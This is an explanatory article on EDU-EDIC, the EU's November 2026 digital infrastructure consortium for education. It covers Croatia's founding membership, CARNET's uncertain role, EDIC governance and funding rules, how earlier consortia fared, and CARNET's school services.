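# Croatia, CARNET and EDU-EDIC, the European consortium for digital infrastructure in education

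## The founding of EDU-EDIC and Croatia's place in it

Eight European Union countries founded the European Digital Infrastructure Consortium on Education (EDU-EDIC) in November 2026 as a legal body to build shared digital services for schools. Its members are Belgium, Croatia, Finland, France, Greece, the Netherlands, Slovenia and Spain, and its seat is in The Hague. It plans to work on digital infrastructure, educational data, artificial intelligence (AI) and support for European makers of educational technology. In *Member States join forces to develop sovereign digital infrastructure on education* (20 November 2026), the European Commission presented the consortium as a way for countries to pool resources and strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty in education.

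Croatia is a founding member of EDU-EDIC. CARNET, the Croatian Academic and Research Network, built much of the digital infrastructure in Croatian schools. It is a public institution that provides internet access, software and support. Its position in the consortium is less clear than Croatia's.

### An EDIC and CARNET

A European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC) is a legal body through which at least three EU countries can build and run digital infrastructure together. The European Parliament and the Council created this type of body in December 2022 by adopting Decision (EU) 2022/2481, the Digital Decade Decision. The countries agree on Statutes, the founding rules on membership, votes, money and liability. The Commission then sets up the consortium through an implementing decision, an act that applies the general law to a particular case.

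An EDIC has legal powers that an agreement between ministries lacks. Four months before it created EDU-EDIC, the Commission created a consortium for cybersecurity skills through *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1416* (European Commission, 2026). Article 1 of the decision gives that consortium legal personality and, in every member state, the widest legal capacity that national law grants to legal entities. The consortium may own property, including intellectual property, sign contracts and go to court. If the decision on EDU-EDIC follows the same model, which is likely, the education consortium can buy software in its own name and own what it pays others to write.

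CARNET is nearly three decades older than this legal form. It began in 1991 as a project of the Croatian Ministry of Science and Technology and became an institution in 1995, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Croatian Academic and Research Network (CARNET)*. The government founded CARNET, which works under the auspices of the Ministry of Science and Education, gets its funding from that ministry's budget, and gives schools, universities and public research institutes internet access. Its network links more than 4,300 institutions, according to its annual work plan, *Plan rada 2026* (2026). CARNET's work also extends beyond networking, and the nine sectors listed in its *Organisation* include ones for education support, AI and the national team that responds to computer security incidents.

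### From the Dutch plan to the launch

The Netherlands took the lead and held exploratory talks with the Commission from March to May 2026. The Commission's June 2026 progress report on multi-country projects, the digital projects that several EU countries carry out jointly, still listed no consortium for education.

On 2 July the Dutch education minister, R.M. Letschert, and the state secretary, Judith Tielen, set out their policy on digital autonomy in a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Digitale leermiddelen* (2026). One of its four lines of action included European cooperation through an EDIC for education. Another was support for existing Dutch programmes on standards and shared services. The ministry expected to work with the Commission outside the consortium on the other two. It would study purchasing conditions and independent cloud and AI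 services with the Commission and Dutch education bodies, and there would be talks between educational institutions, expert bodies, the Dutch government and the Commission.

Four months later the consortium existed in law. The Commission has published two dates for the founding act. Its news page dates the decision to 4 November 2026. InfoEUROPA's *Decisión Consorcio de Infraestructuras Digitales Europeas para la Educación* (2026), from the European documentation centre of the University of Valencia, reproduces the reference in the EU's Official Journal, which is to Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2413 of 3 November, published on 4 November. The reference is the better authority for the day of adoption. The news page probably uses the date on which the decision entered into force. The Commission adopted the cybersecurity decision on 30 June, and it entered into force on 1 July, the day the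 Official Journal published it. If the education decision also contains a clause bringing it into force on publication, the Commission adopted it on 3 November and EDU-EDIC came into being on 4 November.

EDU-EDIC seems to have been founded quickly. For comparison, the Commission created a consortium for agri-food products on 8 September 2026. The preamble to the European Commission's *Decisión de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1978 de la Comisión* (2026) mentions a step that France, Croatia, Italy, the Netherlands and others took almost seven months earlier, on 13 February, apparently their application. The education talks were still exploratory in May, so EDU-EDIC can hardly have taken as long to go from application to decision.

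The founding became public on 5 November, the same day the Commission presented a wider education and skills package, described in Xinhua's *EU unveils education package to tackle declining skills, teacher shortages* (2026). The package responds to poor results in PISA 2025, the international test of 15-year-olds, in which about a third of the EU's pupils fell short in mathematics and slightly fewer in reading. It includes plans to pilot an AI literacy certificate from the school year 2027/28 and two proposed recommendations, on basic skills and on teachers, which the Council had yet to adopt. EDU-EDIC was legally more settled than those proposals because the Commission's decision was already in the Official Journal.

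The public launch followed on Friday 20 November, the day for which the Commission had scheduled an education and skills summit. The Spanish news agency EFE reported in ABC Color's *Bruselas y 8 países de la UE lanzan un consorcio de servicios* (2026) that the Commission and the eight countries set the consortium in motion that day. The legal founding act had taken place more than two weeks earlier, so the launch is best understood as a political event.

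Two of the European Commission's executive vice-presidents supported the consortium in the press release *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium launches today to strengthen digital sovereignty in education*. Henna Virkkunen, responsible for technological sovereignty, called education "one of our most sensitive and strategic sectors" and asked for digital tools that Europe can rely on. Roxana Mînzatu, responsible for skills, linked the consortium to the package of 5 November and promised to work with the member states on cloud infrastructure, AI, secure data exchange and the educational technology sector. Tielen, whom the Commission identified as the Dutch minister for primary and secondary education, said that schools must be able to count on their classroom systems being safe and available. The press release gave no budget and no date for a first service.

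Under the Statutes, any EU country can join later as a member or an observer, according to tportal's *Hrvatska s još sedam država pokrenula europski projekt* (2026), which carried a report from the Croatian news agency Hina. Observers follow the work without the full rights and duties of membership. The Dutch ministers have promised their parliament a progress report on digital autonomy in the first half of 2027, which may give an early indication of what the consortium has begun.

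### Whether CARNET "joined"

The members of EDU-EDIC are states. The Commission lists eight countries and no agencies, and tportal likewise named Croatia, rather than CARNET, as a founder. It is therefore inaccurate to say that CARNET "joined" the consortium if that means it became a member alongside France or Finland.

The statement could still be true in a looser sense. Croatia may have appointed CARNET to represent it in the consortium's meetings, or it may have kept the seat for the ministry and left CARNET to do the technical work, such as connecting Croatian systems to common services. No known public statement by CARNET or the Croatian ministry settles which arrangement applies. That depends on what the Digital Decade Decision and the consortium's Statutes allow a public body to do on behalf of its state, and on what Croatia has notified under them.

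Circumstantial evidence favours some official role for CARNET. For this purpose it is a state institution. The minister appoints its Managing Council, which represents the government as founder. *Nabava licenci i implementacija nove verzije sustava CN riznica* (2026), an EU procurement notice published on TED in April 2026, lists CARNET's legal type as a public-law body controlled by a central government authority. If the ministry wanted to send a technical institution to The Hague, it could therefore send CARNET rather than hire an outside contractor.

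Juraj Bilić, CARNET's assistant director for artificial intelligence, holds Croatia's seat on the committee on AI and education of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and the committee has elected Bilić vice-chair, according to Bug.hr's *Hrvatska dobila potpredsjednika Odbora za umjetnu inteligenciju i obrazovanje Vijeća Europe*. A similar arrangement in EDU-EDIC would be unsurprising, but the committee has its own rules, so it doesn't show how Croatia is represented in the consortium.

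In their July letter, Letschert and Tielen described a similar division of labour in the Netherlands. They wanted central government to coordinate the work for primary and secondary schools, particularly at national and European level, together with Kennisnet, a public organisation that develops digital services for schools, and SIVON, a cooperative through which school boards buy technology. Kennisnet is roughly the Dutch counterpart of CARNET in this field. If Croatia follows that pattern, the ministry will make the decisions and CARNET will do much of the work.

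Croatian schools may hardly notice the legal difference, because the same people at CARNET would probably run the connection either way. The difference matters more for accountability. A representative can cast a vote, but the commitment is the state's, and a parliament or a data protection authority needs to know who instructed the representative.

Croatia had already joined EDICs for language technologies and for digital twins, which are virtual models of cities, and EUROPEUM, which works on blockchain services for public administration. In education, unlike in these fields, Croatia has a single national operator, CARNET, connected to thousands of schools and other institutions. A common service could reach Croatian classrooms through CARNET without a separate installation at each school. This is an inference from the network's design, and neither side has announced such a plan.

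### The four areas of work

The Commission's outline of the programme covers infrastructure, data, AI and EdTech. For infrastructure, the members plan common technical standards, shared governance rules and secure cross-border systems. They also want common data formats and secure means of exchange, so that education data can move between systems and be reused responsibly. In AI, they intend to encourage the development and wider use of trustworthy European tools for learning and teaching. EdTech refers to the companies and products that supply digital technology for teaching and school administration. The planned support is meant to help the European sector, which consists mostly of small and very small firms, and to bring these firms together with public authorities, schools, researchers and open-source communities.

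These descriptions commit the consortium to different amounts of development work. The members would have to write, agree on and maintain the standards and exchange mechanisms. For AI and EdTech, the Commission speaks of fostering and supporting, which could mean a fund, a testing programme or a joint purchase, and need not mean that EDU-EDIC develops any applications itself. The Commission wrote that participating countries "can use" the services, under common rules and according to their needs, and did not present them as compulsory. If Croatia took part in the standards work but kept its present systems, a Croatian school could therefore see little change for years.

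The announcements give less support for cloud services and a common log-in, both of which observers might expect from such a consortium. Mînzatu mentioned cloud infrastructure at the launch, but the Commission's description of the infrastructure area refers only to secure digital infrastructures in general and does not mention a log-in system. The Dutch ministers made identity and access their first priority for digital autonomy at home, arguing that whoever controls the log-in controls access to every other service. As leader of the consortium, the Netherlands has reason to press for the same priority there. It is not known whether the other seven members agree.

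The range of institutions EDU-EDIC covers is also unsettled. The Dutch government told its parliament about the founding in a letter that 1848.nl lists as *Oprichting EDU-EDIC, Europese samenwerking digitale autonomie in het funderend onderwijs* (2026). The title places the cooperation in primary and secondary education. Hina, however, wrote about protecting the data of both pupils and university students. The Commission's usual phrase, "schools, teachers and learners", fits either reading. The question matters in practice for CARNET, which serves schools and universities over one network and would have to decide whether to adopt a common standard for both.

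### Why the founders want it

The Commission gives two main reasons for creating EDU-EDIC. Education systems in the EU increasingly rely on technology from outside the EU, and differences between national systems make it hard to share resources, exchange data securely or introduce the same solution in several countries. Sharing the cost should also reduce duplication and give countries with fewer resources access to tools they could not easily develop alone. These aims only partly support each other. A common standard reduces duplication even if American firms supply the software, whereas preferring European suppliers narrows the choice and may raise the price.

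The Dutch government has explained its motives at greater length. In July its ministers warned that a foreign government could use dependence on non-European technology companies to exert pressure, that the companies could misuse personal data, and that an interruption of their services would do more damage the more schools relied on them. They saw widespread vendor lock-in, a dependence on one supplier so deep that switching is very costly or practically impossible. They were also concerned about teaching, because a school that cannot leave its supplier has to accept the educational choices built into that supplier's products.

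They acknowledged that schools accept this dependence because the large suppliers offer complete packages whose parts work well together. Alternatives exist for many single applications, but they do not form a coherent whole. Switching also takes money and staff time for retraining. A set of European products that is sovereign but awkward to use would therefore leave the main reason for the dependence in place.

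The Dutch ministers argued that primary and secondary schools especially need national and European coordination, because many are small and have little technical expertise, and the problem is too large for a single school board to solve. This argument applies less to Croatia, where CARNET already does centrally much of what Dutch school boards must arrange themselves or through cooperatives. Croatia is more likely to benefit from joint bargaining. *Technologie im Bildungswesen*, by the Belgian broadcaster BRF, reported that the eight countries hope for financial advantages and a stronger position in public tenders, and a country of under four million people has more to gain from bargaining jointly than France or Spain.

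In Croatia, the stated motive is to protect pupils. The news agency Hina reported that the consortium aims to reduce dependence on providers outside the EU and better protect the data of pupils and students, and tportal mentioned the data in its headline. This is Hina's account of the common aims, and the ministry may weigh them differently. The two aims overlap less than the coverage suggests. Moving a class register from an American cloud to a European one changes which governments and courts can demand access to the records. It does not by itself prevent weak passwords, careless access rights or badly secured servers, which are as possible at a Croatian public institution as at an American company.

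## How the consortium is governed and paid for, and how earlier ones fared

The EU's Digital Decade Decision and the consortium's own Statutes govern EDU-EDIC. The Decision, which is public on EUR-Lex, sets out what every EDIC must have, including an assembly, a director and yearly reports. The Statutes cover matters such as votes and contributions. The law requires the Commission to publish some parts of the Statutes but not the rest, so outsiders know the general framework much better than the terms the eight countries negotiated.

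### From application to legal body

An EDIC has to carry out a multi-country project. Under Article 10 of the Digital Decade Decision, such a project needs at least three member states and must serve at least one of six goals, including reducing the EU's dependencies in digital supply chains and promoting digital skills through education and training. The annex to the Decision lists suitable areas of activity. Schools aren't on the list, but it is open-ended and includes common European data infrastructure, which covers at least the data part of EDU-EDIC's programme.

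Before anyone applies, the Commission can help under Article 12 by asking all member states whether they want to take part in a project and what they would contribute. If at least three make an offer, it advises them on the legal form and funding sources. The exploratory talks between the Netherlands and the Commission in spring 2026 would fit this stage, though they may have been less formal.

The countries start the formal procedure by sending the Commission a written application under Article 14(1). It includes a request to set up the EDIC, the proposed Statutes and a technical description of the project. The host country, in EDU-EDIC's case the Netherlands, must also declare whether it recognises the EDIC as an international body for value added tax (VAT) and excise duty. The Commission must reject any application without this declaration.

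The European Commission then assesses the application under Article 14(2), considering the EU's digital objectives, the project's goals and practical matters. In its decision on the cybersecurity skills consortium, it counted technical, financial and administrative capacity among the practical matters. It probably examined the same points for EDU-EDIC, so the founders likely showed it some plan for staff and money, although no such plan is publicly known.

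If the application meets the requirements, the Commission sets up the EDIC by an implementing decision under Article 14(3). A committee of national representatives first gives its opinion on the draft, so countries outside the consortium also have some influence on its creation. When the Commission refuses an application, it must give clear and precise reasons. The countries may still form a consortium by agreement among themselves, but it will not be an EDIC or be covered by the rules described here.

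This procedure has taken about four to seven months in recent cases. France, Italy, Germany and the Netherlands applied for a consortium on digital commons (open software and other shared digital resources) on 8 July 2025. The European Commission approved it on 29 October, according to its *Decyzja wykonawcza Komisji (UE) 2025/2170* (2025), the Polish version of the founding decision. The cybersecurity consortium took just over five months and the agri-food consortium almost seven. If EDU-EDIC moved as fast as the digital commons consortium, its founders applied in mid-July 2026, shortly after the Dutch ministers wrote to parliament about their plans.

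An EDIC becomes a legal person on the day the Commission's decision enters into force (Article 13(3)). Article 13(4) gives every EDIC the same wide legal capacity as the cybersecurity consortium. The Commission repeated the rule in its decision on IMPACTS-EDIC, a consortium for public administration services. The rule applies to EDU-EDIC too, whatever EDU-EDIC's own founding decision adds.

### The assembly, the director and the Commission

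Article 16 requires every EDIC to have at least two bodies, an assembly of members and a director. The assembly has full decision-making powers, adopts the budget and appoints the director, who runs the consortium and represents it legally, for instance when signing contracts. No appointment of a director for EDU-EDIC is publicly known so far. The founders may add other bodies in the Statutes. These could include a technical board with specialists from CARNET and its Dutch counterpart Kennisnet, but that is a guess about how the eight countries might organise the work.

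The Commission takes part in the assembly's deliberations without a vote. It can veto only decisions about project activities financed by an EU programme that it manages centrally. For example, if such a programme paid for the testing of AI tools while the member countries paid for common data standards, the Commission could block a decision about the tests but not one about the standards.

The assembly must make its decisions public within 15 days (Article 16(2)). This may be the most useful rule for Croatian teachers, journalists and members of parliament who want to follow EDU-EDIC. The assembly adopts the first budget and chooses the director, so both decisions should become public soon after the vote. However, the Digital Decade Decision sets no deadline for the assembly's first meeting. The founding assembly of CitiVERSE, the consortium for digital models of cities, met ten months after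 the Commission's decision.

### Members, observers and countries that join later

Only countries that contribute can be members of an EDIC, and only members vote (Article 15(1)). As a member of EDU-EDIC, Croatia must therefore make a financial or non-financial contribution. The Digital Decade Decision doesn't define non-financial contributions, but staff, office space, software and computing capacity are plausible examples. Croatia could offer the working time of CARNET's engineers or let the consortium build on a system CARNET already runs.

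Other EU countries may join an EDIC at any time after its founding, on "fair and reasonable terms" that the Statutes must specify (Article 15(2)). tportal reported that EDU-EDIC would stay open to all EU countries, as every EDIC must. The founders can set conditions, perhaps including a share of earlier costs, but they cannot close membership to other EU countries.

A country that contributes nothing can become an observer, without a vote, by notifying the EDIC (Article 15(3)). The Statutes must specify whether an observer may attend every meeting, speak, see drafts or use the services. Observing lets a government that is unsure about the project stay informed at little cost, but others will write the standards, which it may later have to adopt if it wants to connect its schools.

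Article 15(4) allows the Statutes to admit members other than EU countries, such as international organisations, companies, public bodies and some countries outside the EU. Existing consortia have such members. According to the European Commission's *Progress report on multi-country projects* (2026), Ukraine is a member of IMPACTS-EDIC, and the Region of Flanders is a full member of ALT-EDIC, the consortium for language technologies, where Belgium is only an observer. EU countries must together keep the majority of votes however much the others pay, so a large technology company could finance most of a service for schools without being able to outvote the governments.

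Under Article 13(2) of the law, a member state can have one or more public entities represent it for specified rights and obligations. Croatia could therefore let CARNET vote on technical standards, for example, and keep budget votes for the ministry.

The Decision has much less on how a country leaves. The Statutes must contain a procedure for changes in membership, but the Decision sets no notice period and no rule on what a departing country still owes or may go on using. It requires at least three member states, so EDU-EDIC could lose five of its founders and still meet that minimum. The exit terms will matter more to Croatia with each school system that depends on a common service. A country that leaves a consortium that writes standards mainly loses influence, but if the consortium ran the log-in for Croatian classrooms, Croatia would need a replacement on the day it left.

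### What the Statutes contain and what the public can see

Article 17(1) lists nine subjects that the Statutes of an EDIC must cover. The Commission must attach the provisions on four of them to its founding decision: the name and seat, the duration and winding-up procedure, liability, and the host country's tax declaration (Article 14(5)). The other five are the list of members and observers, the project description with an indicative timeline, the members' duties (including their contributions), the voting rights, and the rules on ownership.

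The publication of Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2413, which InfoEUROPA recorded on 4 November, does not settle the questions that matter most to Croatia, because the law does not require the published annex to contain EDU-EDIC's votes, contributions or ownership rules. No public statement of them is known. The consortium is free to release the full Statutes.

According to the European Commission's guide *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC)*, member states can tailor both contributions and voting rights in the Statutes. If each country has one vote, Croatia has an eighth of the total, the same as France, but it probably has less if votes depend on contributions. The majority required for a decision is just as important. Under a simple majority, five countries could adopt a data standard that Croatia opposes. A unanimity rule would let Croatia block the standard, but it would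 also let any other member delay the work.

Ownership of the software will determine how dependent members become on the consortium. If EDU-EDIC owns the software it pays for and licenses it to members, a country that leaves may lose the right to use it. CARNET could keep running and changing its own copy if the code were published under an open licence, even if Croatia withdrew or the consortium ended. Open licensing would better suit the declared aim of digital sovereignty, because a country can become locked in to a public supplier as well as a private one. It is not known whether the Statutes require open licences.

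The published parts of the cybersecurity consortium's Statutes are one example of how founders handle the four public subjects. Its members set it up for ten years and allowed the assembly to extend that period. They limited their liability for its debts to their contributions, which they listed in a separate annex. They also wrote detailed rules for closing it. EDU-EDIC's founders may have chosen a different term and different rules.

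Article 17 sets out two procedures for amending the Statutes. An amendment to one of the four published subjects, such as moving the seat from The Hague, must follow the same procedure as the original application. For any other amendment, including a new distribution of votes, the EDIC must notify the Commission within 10 days of adoption. The Commission then has 60 days to object, and the change takes effect when that period ends, or earlier if the Commission waives it. The eight countries can therefore redistribute votes among themselves without a new decision in the Official Journal.

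### Debts, disputes and closure

An EDIC is liable for its own debts, and the EU is not (Article 18). Members are liable only up to the amount of their contributions, unless they agree in the Statutes to take on more. If EDU-EDIC kept this default rule and could not pay its debts, Croatia would lose its contribution but would not have to cover the shortfall. This shifts the risk to suppliers, which may ask a young consortium for guarantees or payment in advance.

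EU law and an EDIC's own Statutes govern how it is set up and run internally, and the law of the host country fills the gaps (Article 19). For EDU-EDIC this is Dutch law, which also determines which court hears a dispute between members, between a member and the consortium, or between the consortium and an outsider, unless the EU's Court of Justice has jurisdiction. A Croatian company with an unpaid invoice, or a Croatian ministry that disagreed with the consortium about its contribution, would have to start from Dutch rules on jurisdiction. This is no great obstacle for a ministry with lawyers, but it could matter more to the very small firms that EDU-EDIC wants to support.

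Article 21 requires the consortium to produce a technical account of its activities and a financial report each year. The assembly approves both, sends them to the Commission and makes them public. The Commission can offer guidance on what the activity report should cover, but the Decision doesn't oblige an EDIC to publish figures that would interest schools, such as how many pupils use a service or how many hours it was unavailable, so the members would have to ask for these themselves.

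The assembly can decide to wind up the consortium by the procedure in its Statutes, and it may transfer the activities to another legal entity (Article 20). If an EDIC cannot pay its debts, the host country's insolvency rules apply. Under the cybersecurity consortium's Statutes, once the debts are paid, the members either divide the remaining assets in proportion to their total annual contributions or pass them to a successor that continues the work. A successor would usually be better for a school service, because Croatia's share of the assets would be of little use to a school that had lost access to its class register.

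### Where the money can come from

Neither EDU-EDIC's budget nor the size of Croatia's contribution is publicly known. This is common among EDICs. The European Commission's progress report of June 2026 describes five existing consortia at some length but gives no overall budget for any of them.

An EDIC's budget is based on its members' contributions, which can be supplemented by other revenue, including EU and national grants, according to the European Commission's guide. Under Article 11 of the Digital Decade Decision, multi-country projects can draw on any EU programme whose own rules permit it. Private and other public bodies may also contribute.

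Most of the activities the Commission reports for ALT-EDIC are projects with funding from the Digital Europe Programme, through which the EU pays for the introduction of digital technology. EDU-EDIC could apply for similar grants to develop its data standards or test AI tools. It would have to compete for them, and the Commission would gain its veto over the activities they finance.

Grants are less suitable for keeping a service running, which is a problem for several of the projects that now want to become EDICs. An EDIC is meant to keep Cancer Image Europe, a platform that gives researchers access to medical images, running after its EU project ends. EBRAINS, a network for brain research, relies mainly on two grants of €38 million and €32 million from the EU's research programme, which last until the end of 2029. It plans to add contributions from member states, membership fees and income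 from industry. A school log-in or a system for transferring pupil records has to work every school day for as long as schools rely on it. National contributions would therefore probably have to pay for operation, even if EU grants paid for most of the development.

The Europe Startup Nations Alliance, a body under Portuguese law that wants to become an EDIC, received €8.5 million for its first four years, or a little over €2 million a year. This is the only budget in the progress report that indicates what a small joint organisation costs. The alliance promotes better policies for start-ups and doesn't run a service for millions of pupils. EDU-EDIC could have a similar budget if it only wrote standards and coordinated purchases, but hosting common systems would cost far more.

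Tax exemptions can lower costs somewhat. The cybersecurity consortium pays no VAT on purchases above €300 if they are for its official and exclusive use and serve its non-economic activities. The exemption also covers purchases its members make for it. Under similar rules, EDU-EDIC could buy servers for its own public tasks without paying VAT. If it sold services to schools on a market, purchases for those services would probably not qualify.

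Contributions in kind may appeal to a small country because they need no new line in the budget. But when CARNET assigns an engineer to a European working group, Croatian schools lose some of that engineer's time, and only a replacement paid for by the ministry would make up for it. This work may appear as a Croatian contribution in the consortium's accounts but not in CARNET's own budget.

### How long earlier consortia took to start work

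The Commission lists rapid and flexible set-up as an advantage of an EDIC. Among earlier consortia, this has been truer of the legal founding than of the steps that followed. ALT-EDIC and CitiVERSE, the first two, received their founding decisions on the same day in February 2024. ALT-EDIC was fully operational within a year. CitiVERSE did not complete its legal establishment until March 2025 and appointed its director only in November 2025. EUROPEUM, the blockchain consortium, had existed for 17 months when its director started work.

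The Digital Commons consortium was much quicker. Five months after its founding, it had a director and its first projects, including a pilot for a European fund for open-source technology, according to *Digital Commons EDIC takes shape with more countries, director and first projects* (2026), from the French government's digital department, the Direction interministérielle du numérique.

The table applies each of these intervals to EDU-EDIC, counting from 4 November 2026. The last column is a comparison with other bodies, not a forecast.

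| Consortium and founding decision | Step | Time after the decision | Same interval for EDU-EDIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Commons, 29 October 2025 | Director and first projects (by 1 April 2026) | 5 months | April 2027 |
| CitiVERSE, 7 February 2024 | Founding assembly (12 December 2024) | 10 months | September 2027 |
| ALT-EDIC, 7 February 2024 | Fully operational (January 2025) | 11 months | October 2027 |
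| CitiVERSE | Legal establishment complete (March 2025) | 13 months | December 2027 |
| EUROPEUM, 21 May 2024 | Director starts work (October 2025) | 17 months | March or April 2028 |
| CitiVERSE | Director appointed (November 2025) | 21 months | August 2028 |
| EUROPEUM | Takeover of an existing service complete (end of March 2026) | 22 months | September 2028 |

The range for a director alone runs from spring 2027 to summer 2028, and there are reasons to expect EDU-EDIC in the earlier part. The founders of Digital Commons, the most recent of the four consortia in the table, could learn from the difficulties of the others, and two of those founders, France and the Netherlands, also founded EDU-EDIC. All eight countries have belonged to at least one other EDIC, so none has to learn the legal form from scratch.

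EDU-EDIC was legally established about eight months after exploratory talks began, and that speed is a reason for caution. Other groups have taken much longer. Countries working on a consortium for genetic data chose the EDIC form in March 2023 and finished their application papers only in February 2026. A group for mobility and logistics first informally notified the Commission in June 2023 and had still not applied three years later. Health data raise harder legal questions than most, which explains part of the difference. But the education ministries may also have agreed quickly because they left difficult matters, such as who pays for which service, until after the founding. If so, the delay would come later, in the assembly.

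Sources also differ on when CitiVERSE was established. Under the Digital Decade Decision, it became a legal person when its founding decision took effect, but the Commission's guide dates its legal establishment to 12 December 2024, and the progress report gives March 2025 as the end of the process. A consortium can evidently exist in law for a year before completing all the formalities required in its host country. For a Croatian company that hopes for a contract with EDU-EDIC, a director and an approved budget are therefore more useful signs than a founding date.

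The first annual meeting of EDICs, in November 2025, dealt partly with their common difficulties. According to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants, the Commission has since offered €1 million for a hub to give member states and EDICs legal, operational and strategic help. Applications were due by 1 October 2026, a month before the founding of EDU-EDIC. The hub could supply model contracts or advice on hiring staff. With at least eight EDICs in existence, the money comes to no more than €125,000 for each, so the hub cannot replace a competent team in The Hague.

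### What earlier consortia have delivered

EUROPEUM has the clearest result so far. By the end of March 2026, the Commission had finished transferring to it the European Blockchain Services Infrastructure, a network for public services across borders. Regular operation was due to begin in the second quarter. EUROPEUM needed almost two years after its founding to take full charge of the network, even though the Commission had already built it and run it in pilot projects. As far as is known, EDU-EDIC has no common European school service to inherit, so it may need longer unless it adopts a system that one of its members already runs.

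ALT-EDIC has become the largest consortium, with 17 EU countries as full members. It coordinates or takes part in four EU-funded projects. Three aim to set up a centre for evaluating language technology, help companies adapt large language models, and support start-ups. The fourth, OpenEuroLLM, aims to produce open multilingual models. ALT-EDIC is also preparing to take over a platform for exchanging language data, built for the European Commission under a contract that ends in early 2027. These are substantial activities for an organisation that has been working for less than two years. However, the Commission mostly describes what they are meant to achieve, and its progress report contains no figures on how many people or organisations use the results.

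CitiVERSE has grown from 8 founders to 15 member states, and its management team is in place. The Commission lists CitiVERSE's priorities, which include a common set of tools for city models, but reports no finished product. IMPACTS-EDIC, created in December 2025, was still at the planning stage in June 2026. The cybersecurity and agri-food consortia are too young to judge.

The most relevant lesson for EDU-EDIC is that earlier EDICs have attracted members and EU projects faster than they have put services into everyday use. This is partly because the oldest are less than three years old. It is also because countries can agree on a project plan in a meeting, but a shared service needs technical staff, contracts, security checks and national systems that can connect to it.

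EDU-EDIC may save time by reusing what other consortia produce. Digital Commons is working on a European digital workplace based on openDesk and La Suite Numérique, the German and French governments' alternatives to commercial office software. IMPACTS-EDIC plans to build a secure network for exchanging data between countries and to work on the EU Digital Identity Wallet, an app people can use to prove who they are and share official documents. ALT-EDIC's language models could support teaching tools in smaller languages such as Croatian. None of these projects was designed mainly for schools, and no agreement between EDU-EDIC and the other consortia is publicly known.

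### Croatia's other consortia

Croatia belongs to more EDICs than any other EU country. In June 2026 it was a member of ALT-EDIC, CitiVERSE, EUROPEUM and IMPACTS-EDIC, and at the end of that month it became a founder of the cybersecurity consortium, which makes five confirmed memberships apart from EDU-EDIC. It almost certainly has a sixth in the agri-food consortium, which the Commission set up in September, because it was among the eight countries that applied as members. EDU-EDIC would then be its seventh.

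This table compares the eight founders of EDU-EDIC. It is based on the European Commission's lists from June 2026 and on the assumption that the cybersecurity and agri-food consortia started with the members that applied. These countries may have joined other consortia since then.

| Country | Memberships in other EDICs | Consortia |
|---|---|---|
| Croatia | 6 | ALT-EDIC, CitiVERSE, EUROPEUM, IMPACTS, cybersecurity, agri-food |
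| Netherlands | 5 | ALT-EDIC, CitiVERSE, Digital Commons, IMPACTS, agri-food |
| Slovenia | 5 | ALT-EDIC, CitiVERSE, EUROPEUM, cybersecurity, agri-food |
| France | 4 | ALT-EDIC, CitiVERSE, Digital Commons, agri-food |
| Greece | 4 | ALT-EDIC, EUROPEUM, IMPACTS, cybersecurity |
| Spain | 3 | ALT-EDIC, CitiVERSE, EUROPEUM |
| Belgium | 2 | CitiVERSE, EUROPEUM |
| Finland | 2 | ALT-EDIC, agri-food |

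Croatia's seven memberships bring seven assemblies, seven contributions and seven sets of annual reports and budgets to examine. The subjects range from farm data to blockchain, so the work is probably split among several ministries and agencies. This makes it more manageable, but also makes it harder for any one office to notice when two consortia are building similar things. Croatia may join more consortia. It helped draft an early application for the genetic data consortium in 2023, and it takes part in preparations for the cancer images consortium as an observer or through a participating institution.

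There is no public evidence that Croatia has struggled to keep up with its six consortia, and belonging to so many has let its officials see from the inside why some started faster than others. Slovenia, which has a smaller population, is a member of five of the six and an observer in the other, so the two countries could share the work of preparing for meetings. The risk is that Croatia attends every consortium's meetings but has little influence on the decisions. To use its vote on a technical standard well, it needs someone who has read the draft and knows how it would affect the systems in Croatian schools.

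By June, Digital Commons was the only existing consortium that Croatia had not joined, even as an observer. Its work on open office software is close to what EDU-EDIC's founders want for schools. Croatia could become an observer by notification and without a contribution, although this would take some of an official's time.

Croatia will rely heavily on CARNET's expertise in EDU-EDIC, whichever body formally represents the country. The ministry can judge a budget, but CARNET's engineers know how Croatian schools log in, where their records are stored and which systems could connect to a European service. They also have to keep those systems running while they work on the consortium.

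## What CARNET runs for Croatian schools, and the 2026 data leak

CARNET connects Croatian schools to the internet, maintains the electronic register in which teachers record marks and absences, and supports the systems through which pupils apply to secondary schools and universities. It was also involved in two security incidents in 2026. In June someone published a file that reportedly contained more than 560,000 records of pupils, teachers and other school users. In December CARNET disclosed a smaller incident at one of its suppliers.

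### CARNET as an organisation

The education ministry keeps close control of CARNET. The minister appoints the Managing Council and also chose the chief executive, Hrvoje Puljiz, for a four-year term. According to CARNET, the five-member council that took office in July 2023 consists of two ministry officials, two professors from engineering faculties and a staff representative. A separate Users' Council advises the chief executive. Its members include the heads of the county councils of computer science teachers, so schools have a regular way to bring complaints to management.

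Three of CARNET's nine sectors do most of the technical work that schools depend on. The network sector maintains the backbone and the data centres, and links them to GÉANT, which connects European research and education networks. The computing sector maintains the servers and develops some of the applications itself. The national services sector coordinates the large school systems. It plans upgrades, writes specifications, monitors contracts with suppliers and tests what they deliver. CARNET relies on these outside companies for part of its software, so its security depends partly on theirs.

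Schools can also get help from a helpdesk and from mobile teams based in different regions. The helpdesk handled 9,021 calls and emails in 2025 for the school website hosting service alone, about 5% more than in 2024. The education support sector trains teachers, produces digital teaching materials and studies how software could adapt to individual pupils.

By law, National CERT, CARNET's computer emergency response team, coordinates the response to security incidents on Croatia's public information systems. Schools therefore get help from specialists who already know CARNET's network. But when an incident may involve CARNET's own services, National CERT works for the institution whose conduct is in question, so outside investigators are needed too.

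CARNET's largest projects extend beyond schools and include e-Universities, an €84 million project to bring new digital technology into higher education. Because CARNET can manage a project of this size, it could probably handle a large development contract for EDU-EDIC. Keeping the results in use after project funding ends is harder, as CARNET's earlier e-Schools programme shows.

### What a school receives and what it must do itself

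A school that wants to join the CARNET network applies to the ministry. If the minister agrees, the school signs a contract with CARNET. For full members, CARNET leases a line from a telecommunications company, supplies the equipment that connects the building and covers the cost. How soon a new site goes online depends on CARNET's budget, its procurement and the cables available in the area. Members can also ask CARNET's specialists for help after a security incident, and CARNET maintains a filter to block unsuitable content for pupils.

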